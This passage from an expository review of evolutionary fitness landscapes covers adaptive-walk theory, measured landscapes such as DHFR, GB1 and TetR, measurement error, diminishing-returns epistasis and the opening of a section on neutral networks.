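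The ranking of the rules can also change. With random partners and intermediate values of $K$, reluctant walks ended higher than greedy ones, so taking the biggest available gain is not always the best way to climb a correlated landscape. However, the reluctant walks were extremely long, at several times $L$ steps, so the average site changed several times before the walk stopped.

### The slope at which short walks become long

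On the rough Mount Fuji landscape, which adds random noise to a steady slope of $c$ per step towards a reference string, the change from short to long walks can be abrupt. Park, Szendro and colleagues (2014), in *Phase transition in random adaptive walks on correlated fitness landscapes*, studied random adaptive walks that start at the string furthest from the reference. If the noise has an exponential distribution with mean 1, the average length grows with $L$ in one of three ways:

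$$\text{length} \propto \begin{cases} \ln L/(1-c) & c < 1 \\ (\ln L)^2 & c = 1 \\ L & c > 1 \end{cases}$$

This follows from how the noise part of the current string's fitness changes at each step. A step towards the reference gains $c$ from the slope, so the new string is fitter unless its noise is lower by more than $c$. An exponential variable that exceeds a given threshold does so by 1 on average, so once the noise is above $c$, each step changes it by $1 - c$ on average. The walk gets stuck when the noise reaches about $\ln L$, because hardly any neighbours are then fitter.

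When $c$ is below 1, the noise climbs steadily and reaches the level where the walk stops after about $\ln L/(1-c)$ steps, which is 14 for $L = 1{,}000$ and $c = 0.5$. At exactly $c = 1$, the noise drifts up and down with no trend and takes on the order of $(\ln L)^2$ steps to reach that level, or about 48 for the same $L$. When $c$ is above 1, the noise does not tend to rise. A fixed share of the neighbours nearer the reference stays fitter, and the walk continues until it has corrected a substantial fraction of the sites.

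The threshold depends on where the walk starts and how it chooses each step. It rises from 1 to about 1.2 if the walk starts halfway to the reference, because half of the neighbours then lead away from the reference. It rises to 2 if the walk chooses improvements with probability proportional to their gain, because the noise then changes by $2 - c$ per step. A walk that favours large gains needs a steeper slope to keep going, because more of each gain comes from lucky noise that the next string has to match.

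Only exponential tails produce such a threshold. If the noise has a thinner tail, like the normal or uniform distribution, the walk length is eventually proportional to $L$ for any slope above zero. If the tail is heavier than exponential, the walk length grows only as $\ln L$, however steep the slope. *Greedy adaptive walks on a correlated fitness landscape* (2015) reports the same division for greedy walks. They cross the whole landscape with high probability when tails are thin, but stop after an average of $e - 1$ steps when tails are heavy, as they would with no slope. These results are limits for very long strings, so a gentle slope may make little difference at the string lengths people simulate.

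For any $c$ above zero, an accessible uphill path to the reference almost certainly exists when $L$ is large. Park and colleagues point out that this hardly matters if the noise has a heavy tail, because the walk stops at a string with an exceptionally high noise value long before it reaches the reference.

### Counting steps in microbes

Seetharaman and Jain review experiments that measured walk lengths in the virus φX174, the fungus *Aspergillus nidulans* and the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. The experimenters started with poorly adapted populations of differing fitness, let them evolve until fitness stopped rising, and counted the beneficial mutations that had taken over. Most populations gained two to four, although one φX174 population gained nine.

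These numbers fit the uncorrelated model, but the test is weak because almost any plausible supply of beneficial mutations would give averages in this range. With an exponential tail, an average of two steps requires about 5 fitter neighbours at the start, and an average of four requires about 260. An average of nine would require more than five million. A single population can exceed the average by luck, but nine steps is far above it. With 100 fitter neighbours, Neidhart and Krug's results give a mean of about 3.5 steps and a standard deviation of roughly 1.3.

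The model also predicts shorter walks from fitter starting points. The φX174 and *E. coli* experiments showed this pattern, but the *Aspergillus* experiment found no effect of starting fitness. That result is weaker evidence against the model than it seems, because the predicted effect is only logarithmic and would be hard to detect in walks of two or three steps.

The true walks may be longer than these counts, because a population whose fitness has stopped rising may still gain a rare beneficial mutation, and most of the experiments would miss mutations with very small benefits. Other experiments have measured the tail of the fitness distribution and found examples of all three types, most often the exponential type. But as of Seetharaman and Jain's review, no experiment had measured both the tail and the walk length, so the predicted effect of $\kappa$ was untested.

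The model's least realistic assumption is that the fitnesses of neighbouring genotypes are independent. Neidhart and Krug cite a 2011 study by Miller, Joyce and Wichman that compared the beneficial mutations available at the first and second steps of a walk and found strong evidence of correlation. Hwang and colleagues report that the house-of-cards model overstates the ruggedness of measured landscapes. Correlation should make walks longer than the uncorrelated formulas predict, so the short walks in these experiments don't show that the landscapes are close to random. The populations may have started with few beneficial mutations available, or the experimenters may have stopped counting too early.

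## What measured biological landscapes look like

A microbe population that evolves in a flask passes through only a few genotypes, so watching it reveals little about the routes it did not take. To study those routes, biologists use combinatorially complete landscapes. They choose a set of mutations, build every combination, and measure the fitness of each one. Two versions at each of five sites give $2^5 = 32$ genotypes, few enough to build one by one. Four DNA bases at each of nine positions give $4^9 = 262{,}144$, which experimenters make and test together in a mixed culture, using DNA sequencing to track each variant's share of the population. Completeness matters because a single missing genotype can hide a route or make one of its neighbours look like a peak.

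### Reading peaks and paths from the measurements

We can read such a landscape by drawing an arrow from each genotype to every fitter neighbour. A peak is then a genotype with only incoming arrows (Das, Direito and colleagues, 2020, *Predictable properties of fitness landscapes induced by adaptational tradeoffs*). A mutation shows sign epistasis if its arrow points towards the mutant in some backgrounds and away from it in others. An accessible path follows the arrows at every step. A path is direct if it changes each differing site exactly once, so two genotypes that differ at $d$ sites have $d!$ direct paths between them. An indirect path takes extra steps.

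Franke, Klözer and colleagues (2011), in *Evolutionary Accessibility of Mutational Pathways*, counted direct paths among combinations of eight individually harmful mutations in the fungus *Aspergillus niger*. The landscapes differed widely between sets of four mutations. One set had a single peak, but only 9 of the 24 direct paths to it were accessible. Another had three peaks and no accessible direct path to the highest. A third had four peaks and two accessible paths, so here too the number of peaks was a poor guide to accessibility.

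The best-known small landscape concerns a beta-lactamase, an enzyme that lets bacteria break down penicillin and related antibiotics. In 2006, a team led by Daniel Weinreich measured resistance for all 32 combinations of five mutations. Resistance rose at every step in only 18 of the $5! = 120$ possible orders of the mutations. This landscape lies between an additive one, which would allow all 120 orders, and a random "house-of-cards" one, which would allow one on average.

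With two versions per site, a detour has to undo a mutation or use an extra site. In *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths*, Wu, Dai and colleagues (2016) allowed many more options by testing all 20 amino acids at four sites of GB1, a small part of a bacterial protein that binds antibodies, which gives $20^4 = 160{,}000$ variants. They used binding strength as the fitness. According to the review *How far can you go?*, 2.4% of the variants were fitter than the natural one, and the best was nearly nine times as fit.

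Reciprocal sign epistasis blocked many of the direct paths in GB1, but indirect paths avoided some of these blocks. For example, a site can change to a third amino acid, which is replaced later. Each variant has $4 \times 19 = 76$ neighbours, so there are many detours. Real evolution has fewer, because changing one DNA base can turn a codon (the three bases that encode an amino acid) into only nine others. At least 10 of the 19 possible replacements at each site therefore need two or more base changes.

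### A quarter of a million versions of one enzyme

In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* (2023), Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues mapped a much larger landscape in living *E. coli*. They studied dihydrofolate reductase (DHFR), an essential enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. They edited the bacterial chromosome to produce all combinations of nine neighbouring bases, which encode three amino acids where resistance mutations often appear. They grew the mixed bacteria in six parallel cultures with a low dose of trimethoprim and sequenced them before and after. The changes in frequency gave a fitness value for 261,382 of the 262,144 genotypes.

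Bacteria carrying about 93% of the variants grew as badly as bacteria with a broken copy of the gene. Papkou and colleagues built the landscape from the working variants and any broken ones next to them, keeping only the largest connected set of 135,178 genotypes. It contained 514 peaks, 408 of them less fit than the natural version. The team classed 74 as high peaks, with at least 100 times the natural version's resistance to trimethoprim.

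High peaks made up only 14% of the total, but most adaptive walks ended at one. The team simulated a million walks from random starting points, with each mutation as likely to take over as it would be in a large population. Of these walks, 76.5% ended at a high peak, after 5.6 steps on average. In a more detailed simulation, where different mutants could compete within the same population, the figure was 73.1%.

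So many climbs end at the high peaks because these peaks have very large basins of attraction. Papkou and colleagues count a genotype as part of a peak's basin if at least one accessible path leads from it to the peak, so a genotype can belong to many basins. The median basin contained 28 genotypes for low peaks and 93,597 (69% of the landscape) for high peaks. On average, two high peaks shared 90% of their basins, and nearly half of all genotypes had an accessible path to all 74 high peaks.

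This overlap comes largely from one position in the enzyme. Nearly all working variants, and all 74 high peaks, have either aspartate or glutamate as amino acid 27. The two are chemically similar and have similar codons, so a mutation can often replace one with the other without breaking the enzyme. Of the walks to high peaks, 78% began by acquiring one of these two amino acids. Few routes from there lead to a low peak. The average genotype had about 1,200 shortest accessible paths to high peaks and only two to low ones.

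Direct paths were also much more likely to be accessible than on a random landscape. From five steps away, 21% of the shortest paths to a high peak were accessible, compared with 0.8% expected on a house-of-cards landscape and 15% that Weinreich's team found for beta-lactamase. The share falls with distance, to 1% at nine steps. But nine changes can occur in 362,880 orders, so 1% can still leave thousands of routes.

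Because there are so many routes, it is much easier to predict that a population will become resistant than to predict which sequence it will end up with. On average, 1,000 walks from the same genotype reached about 30 different high peaks. But from 21% of starting genotypes, none of the 1,000 walks reached a high peak.

### Whether the DHFR result needs a new explanation

Papkou and colleagues argued that classical models such as the NK model can't explain this combination of ruggedness and easy climbing. They estimated that a maximally rugged landscape would have about as many peaks as theirs. Li and Zhang (2025), in *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes*, repeated the walks and got almost the same success rate, 76.4%, but found a mistake in the ruggedness estimate.

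A genotype with 27 neighbours has a 1 in 28 chance of being a peak if all fitnesses are random. Papkou and colleagues multiplied this by the 18,029 working genotypes, which gives about 644 peaks. But a working genotype is fitter than its broken neighbours, so its chance of being a peak is higher than 1 in 28. Li and Zhang instead shuffled the measured fitnesses among the genotypes and counted the peaks. They found 5,913 on average when they shuffled all the fitnesses and 1,487 when they shuffled only those of the working genotypes. The real landscape has 514 peaks, so it is much smoother than a random one by either comparison.

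They then built rough Mount Fuji landscapes and adjusted the noise until the share of genotypes that were peaks matched the DHFR data. Walks on these landscapes generally reached high peaks more often than walks on the DHFR landscape did. An old model with moderate noise therefore already predicts that most walks will end on a high peak, so the DHFR result doesn't require an unusual kind of landscape.

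The rate for DHFR is also atypical of measured landscapes. Li and Zhang examined six, including GB1, and found that the share of walks reaching the highest 14% of peaks ranged from 32.4% to 96.9%. On house-of-cards landscapes the share is about 25%, which exceeds 14% because even there walks are more likely to end at fitter genotypes. Higher peaks had larger basins in all six landscapes, but the landscape with the strongest link between height and basin size, that of a fluorescent protein from a sea anemone, had the lowest share of walks reaching the highest peaks. In the simulated landscapes, ruggedness affected this share far more than the strength of that link did.

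### Binding sites in bacterial DNA

Some of the most rugged measured landscapes come from transcription factors, proteins that control genes by binding to short stretches of nearby DNA. Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner varied eight bases in a site where the transcription factor TetR binds (*The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape of the bacterial transcription factor TetR*, 2024). They placed the site next to a gene for a fluorescent protein, so stronger binding made the bacteria dimmer. The landscape had 2,092 peaks among 17,765 variants, but only 58 of the peaks repressed the gene more strongly than the natural site. About 20% of simulated walks reached one of those 58.

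*The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators* (2026), from the same team, reports three more landscapes, for the proteins CRP, Fis and IHF, which help control many genes. Each landscape had more than 2,000 peaks. Walks reached a peak stronger than the natural site 10% of the time for CRP, 15% for Fis and 13% for IHF, almost three times as often as on shuffled versions of the same data. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 76.5% for DHFR, because high peaks make up only 3% to 8% of the peaks here. These landscapes also describe binding strength, and the strongest binding is not always best for the organism.

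The table compares the number of peaks in each landscape with the average number after shuffling. The first six rows use counts from Li and Zhang, and the last four use counts from Westmann and colleagues.

| Landscape | Genotypes measured | Share of all combinations | Peaks | Peaks as a share of the shuffled number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DHFR, connected set | 135,178 | (a subset) | 514 | 9% |
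| GB1 | 149,362 | 93% | 182 | 9% |
| Coronavirus spike protein | 32,739 | 99.9% | 135 | 7% |
| Fluorescent protein | 8,192 | 100% | 75 | 13% |
| Yeast transfer RNA | 4,176 | 81% | 85 | 27% |
| *E. coli* ribosome-binding site | 197,890 | 75% | 2,388 | 27% |
| TetR binding site | 17,765 | 27% | 2,092 | 77% |
| CRP binding site | 31,975 | 49% | 2,154 | 93% |
| Fis binding site | 43,222 | 66% | 2,312 | 96% |
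| IHF binding site | 41,325 | 63% | 2,453 | 103% |

By this measure, the CRP, Fis and IHF landscapes have about as many peaks as random ones. But they are far from complete, and a genotype can look like a peak because its fitter neighbours weren't measured. Each TetR variant has 24 possible neighbours, and the team measured only about eight on average. If all fitnesses were random, a genotype would have a 1 in 9 chance of being fitter than eight neighbours, but only a 1 in 25 chance of being fitter than all 24.

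Westmann and colleagues report that the missing genotypes aren't skewed towards strong or weak binding sites. That makes a systematic bias less likely, but if a supposed peak has 16 untested neighbours, one of them may still be higher. Li and Zhang found that removing a quarter of the genotypes from simulated landscapes hardly changed the success of climbs, but the TetR data lack nearly three quarters. Comparing the measured data with shuffled data is fairer than using the raw peak count because both datasets have the same gaps. Even so, the true landscapes probably have fewer traps than the measured ones.

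### False peaks from measurement error

Measurement error can also create false peaks. If an experiment slightly underestimates all the fitter neighbours of a genotype, or overestimates the genotype itself, the genotype looks like a peak. Song and Zhang showed in 2021 that random errors make landscapes appear more rugged than they are. An additive landscape with a steady slope plus independent errors is exactly the rough Mount Fuji model, so the effect is easy to calculate. In the earlier example with 20 sites, where each step was worth half the range of the noise, errors of that size would produce about 240 peaks on a landscape that really has one.

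The broken DHFR variants probably show this effect. When Li and Zhang put back all the variants that Papkou's team had left out, the number of peaks rose from 514 to 4,055. Judging by fitness, those variants are no more likely to have a working enzyme than variants with two stop codons in the gene, so many of the differences between them are likely to be measurement error. Such error also affects the comparison with rough Mount Fuji landscapes, because some of the noise needed to match the data may come from the experiment rather than from interactions between mutations.

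Both teams checked whether measurement error could explain their main results. Papkou and colleagues had little power to detect fitness differences below 5%, and 11% of neighbouring genotype pairs differed by less than that. Treating those differences as ties made the walks longer, but the high peaks remained accessible. On the TetR landscape, Westmann and colleagues treated two variants as equal if their difference was within the experimental noise. Many peaks then merged into plateaus, and the share of walks reaching a high peak rose from 20% to between 25% and 37%. They also remeasured 45 of the strongest binding sites and found them on average 14.6% stronger than the natural site, so the high peaks are unlikely to be due to measurement error alone.

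Error is a more serious problem for claims about individual interactions. *Variations and predictability of epistasis on an intragenic fitness landscape* (Baheti, Raj and Saini, 2025) uses the DHFR data to examine whether two mutations interact the same way in every background. It classifies each interaction as positive, negative, absent or one of several kinds of sign epistasis. Changing one base elsewhere in the segment changed the classification more than half the time. The classification also changed often in the five-mutation beta-lactamase landscape, and the paper describes epistasis as "fluid".

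If this is right, measuring a pair of mutations in one background is a poor guide to how they will interact later in a climb. But the journal *eLife* judged the study's evidence inadequate, partly because the analysis ignored measurement noise. One result supports this criticism. Synonymous mutations, which change the DNA but not the protein, changed the classification about 45% of the time in fit backgrounds and 75% of the time in unfit ones. Such mutations can have real effects, but it is hard to see why they would matter more when the enzyme hardly works. Random error would easily produce this pattern, because the true differences between barely working variants are small.

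### A few sites from a whole genome

Each of these landscapes covers at most 15 sites, while a bacterial genome has millions. An extra site can open a path up from an apparent peak, as the earlier three-site example showed, but an accessible path stays accessible as long as the rest of the genome does not change. Small landscapes are therefore better evidence that a path exists than that none does, although with more sites a population may evolve towards a different peak.

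Whether extra sites help in practice is less clear. Franke and colleagues found that larger subsets of the *Aspergillus* mutations had, on average, more accessible direct paths to the best genotype. In their rough Mount Fuji simulations, the chance of having at least one such path also rose once the strings were long enough. But on NK landscapes with fixed $K$, accessible paths become rarer as strings grow, by the theorem given earlier. Baheti and colleagues report that the highest DHFR peak also becomes harder to reach as the analysis includes more of the nine sites, though they ignore noise, which is a problem here too.

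Detours also matter more in some landscapes than in others. In the DHFR landscape, the shortest accessible path to a high peak averaged 6.65 steps, compared with 6.06 for the shortest path overall, so Papkou and colleagues concluded that detours contribute little there. In the TetR landscape, the averages were 7.5 and 5.4. Li and Zhang cite a 2022 study by Greenbury and colleagues in which peaks that were inaccessible with few sites often became accessible with very many. The difficulty is then to find an improvement among many equally fit genotypes. No measured landscape is large enough to test this directly.

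A measured landscape also describes only one environment. Quanta Magazine's *Evolving Bacteria Can Evade Barriers to 'Peak' Fitness* points out that a different antibiotic dose or temperature would have given Papkou's team a different landscape. A model by Das and colleagues shows how this can happen. In the model, each mutation makes bacteria more tolerant of the drug but slows their growth without it. In one example, mutation A multiplies drug-free growth by 0.8 and tolerance by 1.3, while mutation B multiplies them by 0.5 and 2.5. The table gives the resulting growth rates, with doses expressed as multiples of the dose that halves the original strain's growth.

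| Dose | Neither | A | B | Both | Peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.39 | neither |
| 1.4 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.34 | A and B |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.22 | both |

The mutations don't interact in their effects on drug-free growth or tolerance, but their effects on growth at the middle dose show reciprocal sign epistasis. With more mutations, the model produces very rugged landscapes at intermediate doses, but every peak is accessible from the original strain. The model is therefore one explanation of how a landscape can be both rugged and easy to climb. It probably doesn't explain the DHFR landscape, because Papkou and colleagues report that a trade-off between growth with and without the drug doesn't fit their data.

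## Shrinking gains in fitter backgrounds

Adaptation can slow long before a population reaches a fitness peak. Microbes adapting to a new laboratory environment usually gain a lot of fitness early on and progressively less later, as in the multi-decade *E. coli* experiment. Biologists call this pattern declining adaptability. One common explanation is diminishing-returns epistasis, where the same beneficial mutation gives a smaller gain in a fitter genotype.

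### Shrinking gains with and without a ceiling

In the simplest version, the gain $s$ falls in a straight line as the fitness $x$ of the background rises:

$$s = a - bx$$

The gain reaches zero at $x = a/b$, which acts as a ceiling. If $b$ is between 0 and 1, each such step closes a fraction $b$ of the distance to the ceiling, because $a - bx = b(a/b - x)$. A climb that starts at zero therefore reaches, after $n$ steps,

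$$x_n = \frac{a}{b}\left(1 - (1-b)^n\right)$$

With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, the ceiling is 0.5 and each step closes a fifth of the remaining gap, so fitness keeps rising but never exceeds 0.5.

Gains can also shrink without putting an upper limit on their total. Under the law $s = 0.1/(1+2x)$, the first gain is again 0.1 and gains initially fall at the same rate, but they never reach zero. The table compares the fitness that the two climbs reach.

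| Steps | $s = 0.1 - 0.2x$ | $s = 0.1/(1+2x)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 9.5 |

After three steps, fitness has risen by almost the same amount under both laws, so an experiment that follows only a few mutations can hardly tell them apart.

A real population slows down even more than the table suggests, because halving a mutation's gain also halves its chance of taking over, which doubles the average wait for one that does. If beneficial mutations arise at a constant rate, the gap to the ceiling under the linear law eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/time, much more slowly than geometrically.

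### The same mutation in different backgrounds

Fitness gains can shrink over time without epistasis, so a slowing fitness curve isn't enough to establish diminishing returns. Suppose a population can acquire five independent mutations that raise fitness by 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 units, and the largest take over first. Each gain will be smaller than the last. To rule out this explanation, experimenters have to measure the effect of the same mutation in several backgrounds.

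*Negative epistasis between beneficial mutations in an evolving bacterial population* (Khan et al., 2011) reports the fitness of all 32 combinations of the first five mutations that spread through a population of *E. coli*. The larger the expected benefit of a combination, the further the actual benefit fell short, though one mutation showed the opposite pattern. Sign epistasis was rare, so the mutations nearly always still helped.

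In *Diminishing Returns Epistasis Among Beneficial Mutations Decelerates Adaptation*, Chou, Chiu and colleagues (2011) used *Methylobacterium* that depended on two foreign genes to grow on methanol. They combined beneficial mutations at four places in the genome, all from one evolving lineage. Three gave a smaller percentage benefit in fitter backgrounds. All three reduced defects in cell shape that the foreign genes caused, so each presumably had less damage to repair once another had spread. But measuring benefits as percentages may matter, because a fixed absolute gain is a smaller percentage of a higher growth rate.

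### Fitter founders gain less

In 2014, Sergey Kryazhimskiy and colleagues founded 640 yeast populations, ten from each of 64 closely related strains, and let them evolve for 500 generations. Populations with less fit founders gained more, as Reddy and Desai (2021) show in a plot of the results in *Global epistasis emerges from a generic model of a complex trait*. Kryazhimskiy's team also knocked out three genes whose loss was beneficial, and each knockout helped less in fitter strains.

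A much larger experiment used yeast strains that each lack one gene. Persson, Stenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptation of the yeast gene knockout collection is near-perfectly predicted by fitness*, grew 18,432 populations from 4,639 of these strains on arsenite, a toxic form of arsenic. They measured how much each population shortened its doubling time over 75 generations. The starting doubling time explained about 90% of the differences between strains. Which gene was missing hardly mattered, even when that gene repaired DNA or helped proteins fold.

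The 90% figure mostly shows that the strains converged. Improvement is the starting doubling time minus the final one, so if every strain ended at the same doubling time, the starting time would predict the improvement perfectly, whatever caused the convergence. Persson and colleagues rule out one cause, a hard limit on growth, because the adapting populations still grew more slowly than ordinary yeast without arsenite.

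They then recreated the changes that account for almost all arsenite adaptation in ordinary yeast. Losing the gene *FPS1* or *ASK10* lets less arsenite into the cell, and an extra copy of *ARR3* pumps more of it out. The team deleted *FPS1* or *ASK10* in 464 knockout strains and added a copy of *ARR3* to 140. All three changes helped most in the strains that grew worst on arsenite. This makes sense because a cell that keeps arsenite out no longer suffers from its other weaknesses in handling arsenite.

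### Harmful mutations cost more

Fitter backgrounds can also make harmful mutations worse. In 2019, Milo Johnson and colleagues put 91 mutations, most of them harmful, into about 145 yeast strains from a cross between two distantly related parents. Each mutation was a piece of DNA inserted into or near a gene. On average, the mutations did more damage in fitter strains, a pattern biologists call increasing-costs epistasis.

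Those strains differed at tens of thousands of sites, so the pattern might not hold as a single population adapts. Johnson and Desai tested this in *Mutational robustness changes during long-term adaptation in laboratory budding yeast populations* (2022) by putting the same 91 mutations into yeast from different stages of an evolution experiment that spanned 8,000 to 10,000 generations. Six populations had evolved in a rich medium at 30°C and six in a simpler medium at 37°C. In the rich medium, the mutations became more harmful on average as the populations adapted. In the simpler medium, the average effect showed no consistent trend.

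Mutations differed widely in how their effects changed with background fitness. In the rich medium, 33 of 77 had worse effects in fitter backgrounds and 9 had better ones. In the simpler medium, 17 of 74 had worse effects and 13 had better ones. Background fitness was a fairly weak predictor of a particular mutation's effect along these climbs, typically explaining less than a fifth of the variation. A model with specific interactions that began partway through the experiment explained 54% in the rich medium and 41% in the simpler one. That model has more parameters, but it also did better on a measure that penalises them.

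### Regression to the mean

Measurement error can produce diminishing returns where none exist. If an assay overestimates the fitness of a background, that background looks fitter than it is. A mutation added to it also looks less beneficial, because the experimenter subtracts the overestimate to calculate the gain. A plot of gain against background fitness therefore slopes downwards even if the true gain is the same everywhere. The false slope is

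$$-\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

where $\sigma_x$ is the spread of the true background fitnesses and $\sigma_e$ is the typical error. If the backgrounds vary by 3% and the error is 1%, the slope is −0.1. If both are 3%, it is −0.5.

Error probably doesn't explain the main results. When Persson and colleagues repeated the arsenite experiment on 345 strains with 12 to 16 populations each instead of three to six, starting doubling time explained more of the variation, up to 96%. Averaging over more populations reduces error, so a correlation caused by error should have weakened. Schoustra, Hwang and colleagues (2016) corrected for shared error in *Diminishing-returns epistasis among random beneficial mutations in a multicellular fungus* and found a slightly stronger trend.

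The choice of mutations can also bias the results. Draghi and Plotkin (2013) point out that mutations that happened to spread together may interact differently from other sets. Each one spread because it was beneficial in one background, so its benefit may well be smaller in others. Schoustra and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting mutations that had arisen separately in the fungus *Aspergillus nidulans*. They crossed 55 pairs with similar effects, and only three pairs gave a larger benefit than the sum of their separate benefits.

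A different kind of regression to the mean is a real property of rugged landscapes, so better measurement would not remove it. On a house-of-cards landscape, where fitnesses are random, a fitter genotype gains less or loses more from a mutation, on average. *Global epistasis on fitness landscapes* (Diaz-Colunga, Skwara and colleagues, 2023) shows that every mutation's effect then declines linearly with the fitness of its background, with a slope of about −1.

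### Three explanations

Fisher's geometric model explains diminishing returns as the result of traits approaching an optimum. It treats an organism as a point in a space of traits, and fitness falls with distance from the optimum. Mutations shift the point, and their shifts add up. With one trait and fitness equal to minus the squared distance, a mutation that moves the trait one unit towards the optimum raises fitness by 19 from ten units away, by 9 from five units away and by 1 from one unit away. At the optimum, the same mutation overshoots and lowers fitness by 1. The model also predicts that pairs of larger mutations fall further short of the sum of their separate benefits, as Schoustra and colleagues found in their fungus.

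A saturating curve can produce the linear law. Diaz-Colunga and colleagues give an example in which mutations add to a hidden quantity $\lambda$ and fitness is $x = 1 - e^{-\lambda}$. A mutation that adds $\delta$ to $\lambda$ then raises fitness by $(1-x)(1-e^{-\delta})$, which falls linearly to zero at $x = 1$. A mutation that subtracts $\delta$ lowers fitness by $(1-x)(e^{\delta}-1)$, so harmful mutations also do less harm in fitter backgrounds. The 2019 yeast experiment found the opposite, so this kind of curve can't be the whole explanation.

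A second possibility is modular epistasis, where a mutation's benefit depends on the state of its own pathway and not on overall fitness. Suppose two enzymes with activities $E_1$ and $E_2$ work in sequence, and their output is $1/(1/E_1 + 1/E_2)$. If both activities start at 1, doubling $E_1$ adds 0.17 and doubling it again adds 0.13, because the second enzyme increasingly limits the output. If $E_2$ is 4 instead, the first doubling of $E_1$ adds 0.53. Improving one enzyme therefore reduces the benefit of improving it further and increases the benefit of improving the other.

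If modules matter, equally fit strains with different defects should adapt at different rates. In *Modular epistasis and the compensatory evolution of gene deletion mutants*, Rojas Echenique, Kryazhimskiy and colleagues (2019) evolved 740 yeast populations from 37 strains that each lacked one gene. Initial fitness explained 46% of the variation in gains, and the module of the missing gene explained another 26%. The strain without *LAT1* and the strain without *ELP4* both started about 14% below normal, but the first gained 9.2% on average and the second 2.7%. Modules seem less important in the arsenite experiment, where the same mutations gave smaller benefits in fit strains with many different missing genes.

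Reddy and Desai offer a statistical explanation that doesn't need an optimum or a pathway. If fitness depends on 100 interactions between genes, each of which adds or subtracts one unit, a genotype with 50 positive and 50 negative interactions has a fitness of zero. Selection favours genotypes with more positive interactions, so a well-adapted genotype might have 70 positive and 30 negative, for a fitness of 40. A mutation that reverses ten interactions at random will then reverse seven positive and three negative ones on average, which lowers fitness by 8. At a fitness of zero, the same mutation has no effect on average. Such a mutation has a 37% chance of being beneficial at a fitness of zero and a 4% chance at 40.

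In general, a mutation that affects a fraction $v$ of the interactions has an effect of

$$s = -2v(x - \bar{x}) + \text{random scatter}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average fitness of all possible genotypes. This is the linear law with $b = 2v$, and a mutation with an effect of its own shifts the line up or down. The argument covers harmful mutations as well as beneficial ones. It also predicts how far individual backgrounds should scatter around the line, because the variance of the scatter is proportional to $v(1-v)$. For small $v$, mutations with steeper slopes should scatter more.

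| Explanation | Cost of harmful mutations in fitter backgrounds | Same mutation in equally fit backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| One saturating trait | falls | same effect |
| Modules | depends on the module | effect depends on which module is impaired |
| Many independent interactions | rises | effects scatter, more widely for steeper slopes |

When Reddy and Desai tested the scatter prediction on the 91 mutations from the 2019 experiment, it explained 42% of the differences in scatter between mutations, which is decent support but leaves more than half unexplained. A linear trend may not require very many interactions. *Epistasis and evolution* (Johnson, Reddy and Desai, 2023) describes a yeast study that built 875 of the 1,024 combinations of ten mutations, in which five to ten interactions were enough to produce such a trend. The explanations can also operate together, since a cell can have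 both saturating pathways and many interactions between them.

### When returns increase

The exception in the *E. coli* experiment was a mutation in the gene *pykF*, which helped more in fitter backgrounds. Diaz-Colunga and colleagues explain why with a simple rule. Suppose mutation 2 makes a background fitter by $\delta_2$ and changes the benefit of mutation 1 by $\varepsilon$. If $\delta_2$ and $\varepsilon$ have the same sign, mutation 1 helps more in fitter backgrounds, and if they have opposite signs it helps less. With several partners, the slope for mutation $i$ is approximately

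$$\frac{\sum_j \varepsilon_{ij}\,\delta_j}{\sum_j \delta_j^2}$$

where $\delta_j$ and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ are averages over backgrounds. All five *E. coli* mutations were beneficial, so the signs of the interactions decided the slopes. The *pykF* mutation interacted positively with the other four. Three mutations had a strong negative interaction with their most beneficial partner and showed diminishing returns. For the last one, positive and negative interactions roughly cancelled out.

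Reddy and Desai's theory also allows for this. The slope is guaranteed to be downward only if a mutation's interactions are strong enough relative to the separate effects of its partners. Otherwise it can be upward or downward, and the yeast data include both.

Declining adaptability has its own exceptions. Johnson, Reddy and Desai describe an experiment with four *E. coli* strains so distantly related that two shared only 57% of their genes. Less fit mutants of the same strain adapted faster, but this pattern did not hold across strains. Udekwu and Marx (2026), in *Does adaption require a complex symphony or just "three chords and the truth?"*, still describe diminishing returns as a generic trend, at least when researchers test mutations in the environment that selected them.

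### Whether the total gain has a limit

In Reddy and Desai's model, fitness can either plateau or keep rising ever more slowly, depending on how widely $v$ varies between genes. If every gene takes part in the same fraction of interactions, beneficial mutations become exponentially rare as fitness rises, and fitness levels off sharply.

If $v$ varies widely, fitness keeps rising. In the earlier example, a mutation that reverses ten interactions is almost never beneficial at a fitness of 40, but one that reverses a single interaction still has a 30% chance of being beneficial, although it gains only 2. As fitness rises, the mutations that take over affect fewer interactions and give smaller gains. Reddy and Desai calculate that fitness then grows with time $t$ as $t^{1/5}$, and the number of accepted mutations as $t^{2/5}$. Each doubling of fitness therefore takes four times as many mutations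 and 32 times as long as the one before.

This result assumes a very large number of genes. A finite genome has a best genotype, so fitness must eventually stop growing, but that point may be too far away to matter. Direct evidence is scarce because the late stages take so long. Reddy and Desai couldn't simulate whole genotypes through those stages, so they simulated the climb from their formula for mutation effects.

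An early slowdown may also be a poor guide to later evolution. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) reports that data from long-running bacterial populations fit a two-stage model, in which diminishing returns dominate at first and mutations then accumulate steadily with no further change in the distribution of their effects.

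## Neutral networks: moving without improving

A search that accepts ties can keep moving across a plateau of equally fit neighbouring candidates, and may drift to a point with a better neighbour. Biologists call such a plateau a neutral network. They became interested in neutral changes after 1968, when Motoo Kimura suggested that most of the mutations that accumulate in a population have almost no effect on fitness and spread by chance.

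### Many sequences, one structure

RNA is the standard example. An RNA molecule is a string of bases of four kinds (A, C, G and U). It folds back on itself as G pairs with C, A with U and, more weakly, G with U. Programs can predict the pattern of pairs, called the secondary structure, from the sequence. Many sequences share a structure because many mutations leave the pairs intact. For example, two single mutations can turn a G–C pair into G–U and then A–U, and the bases stay paired throughout.

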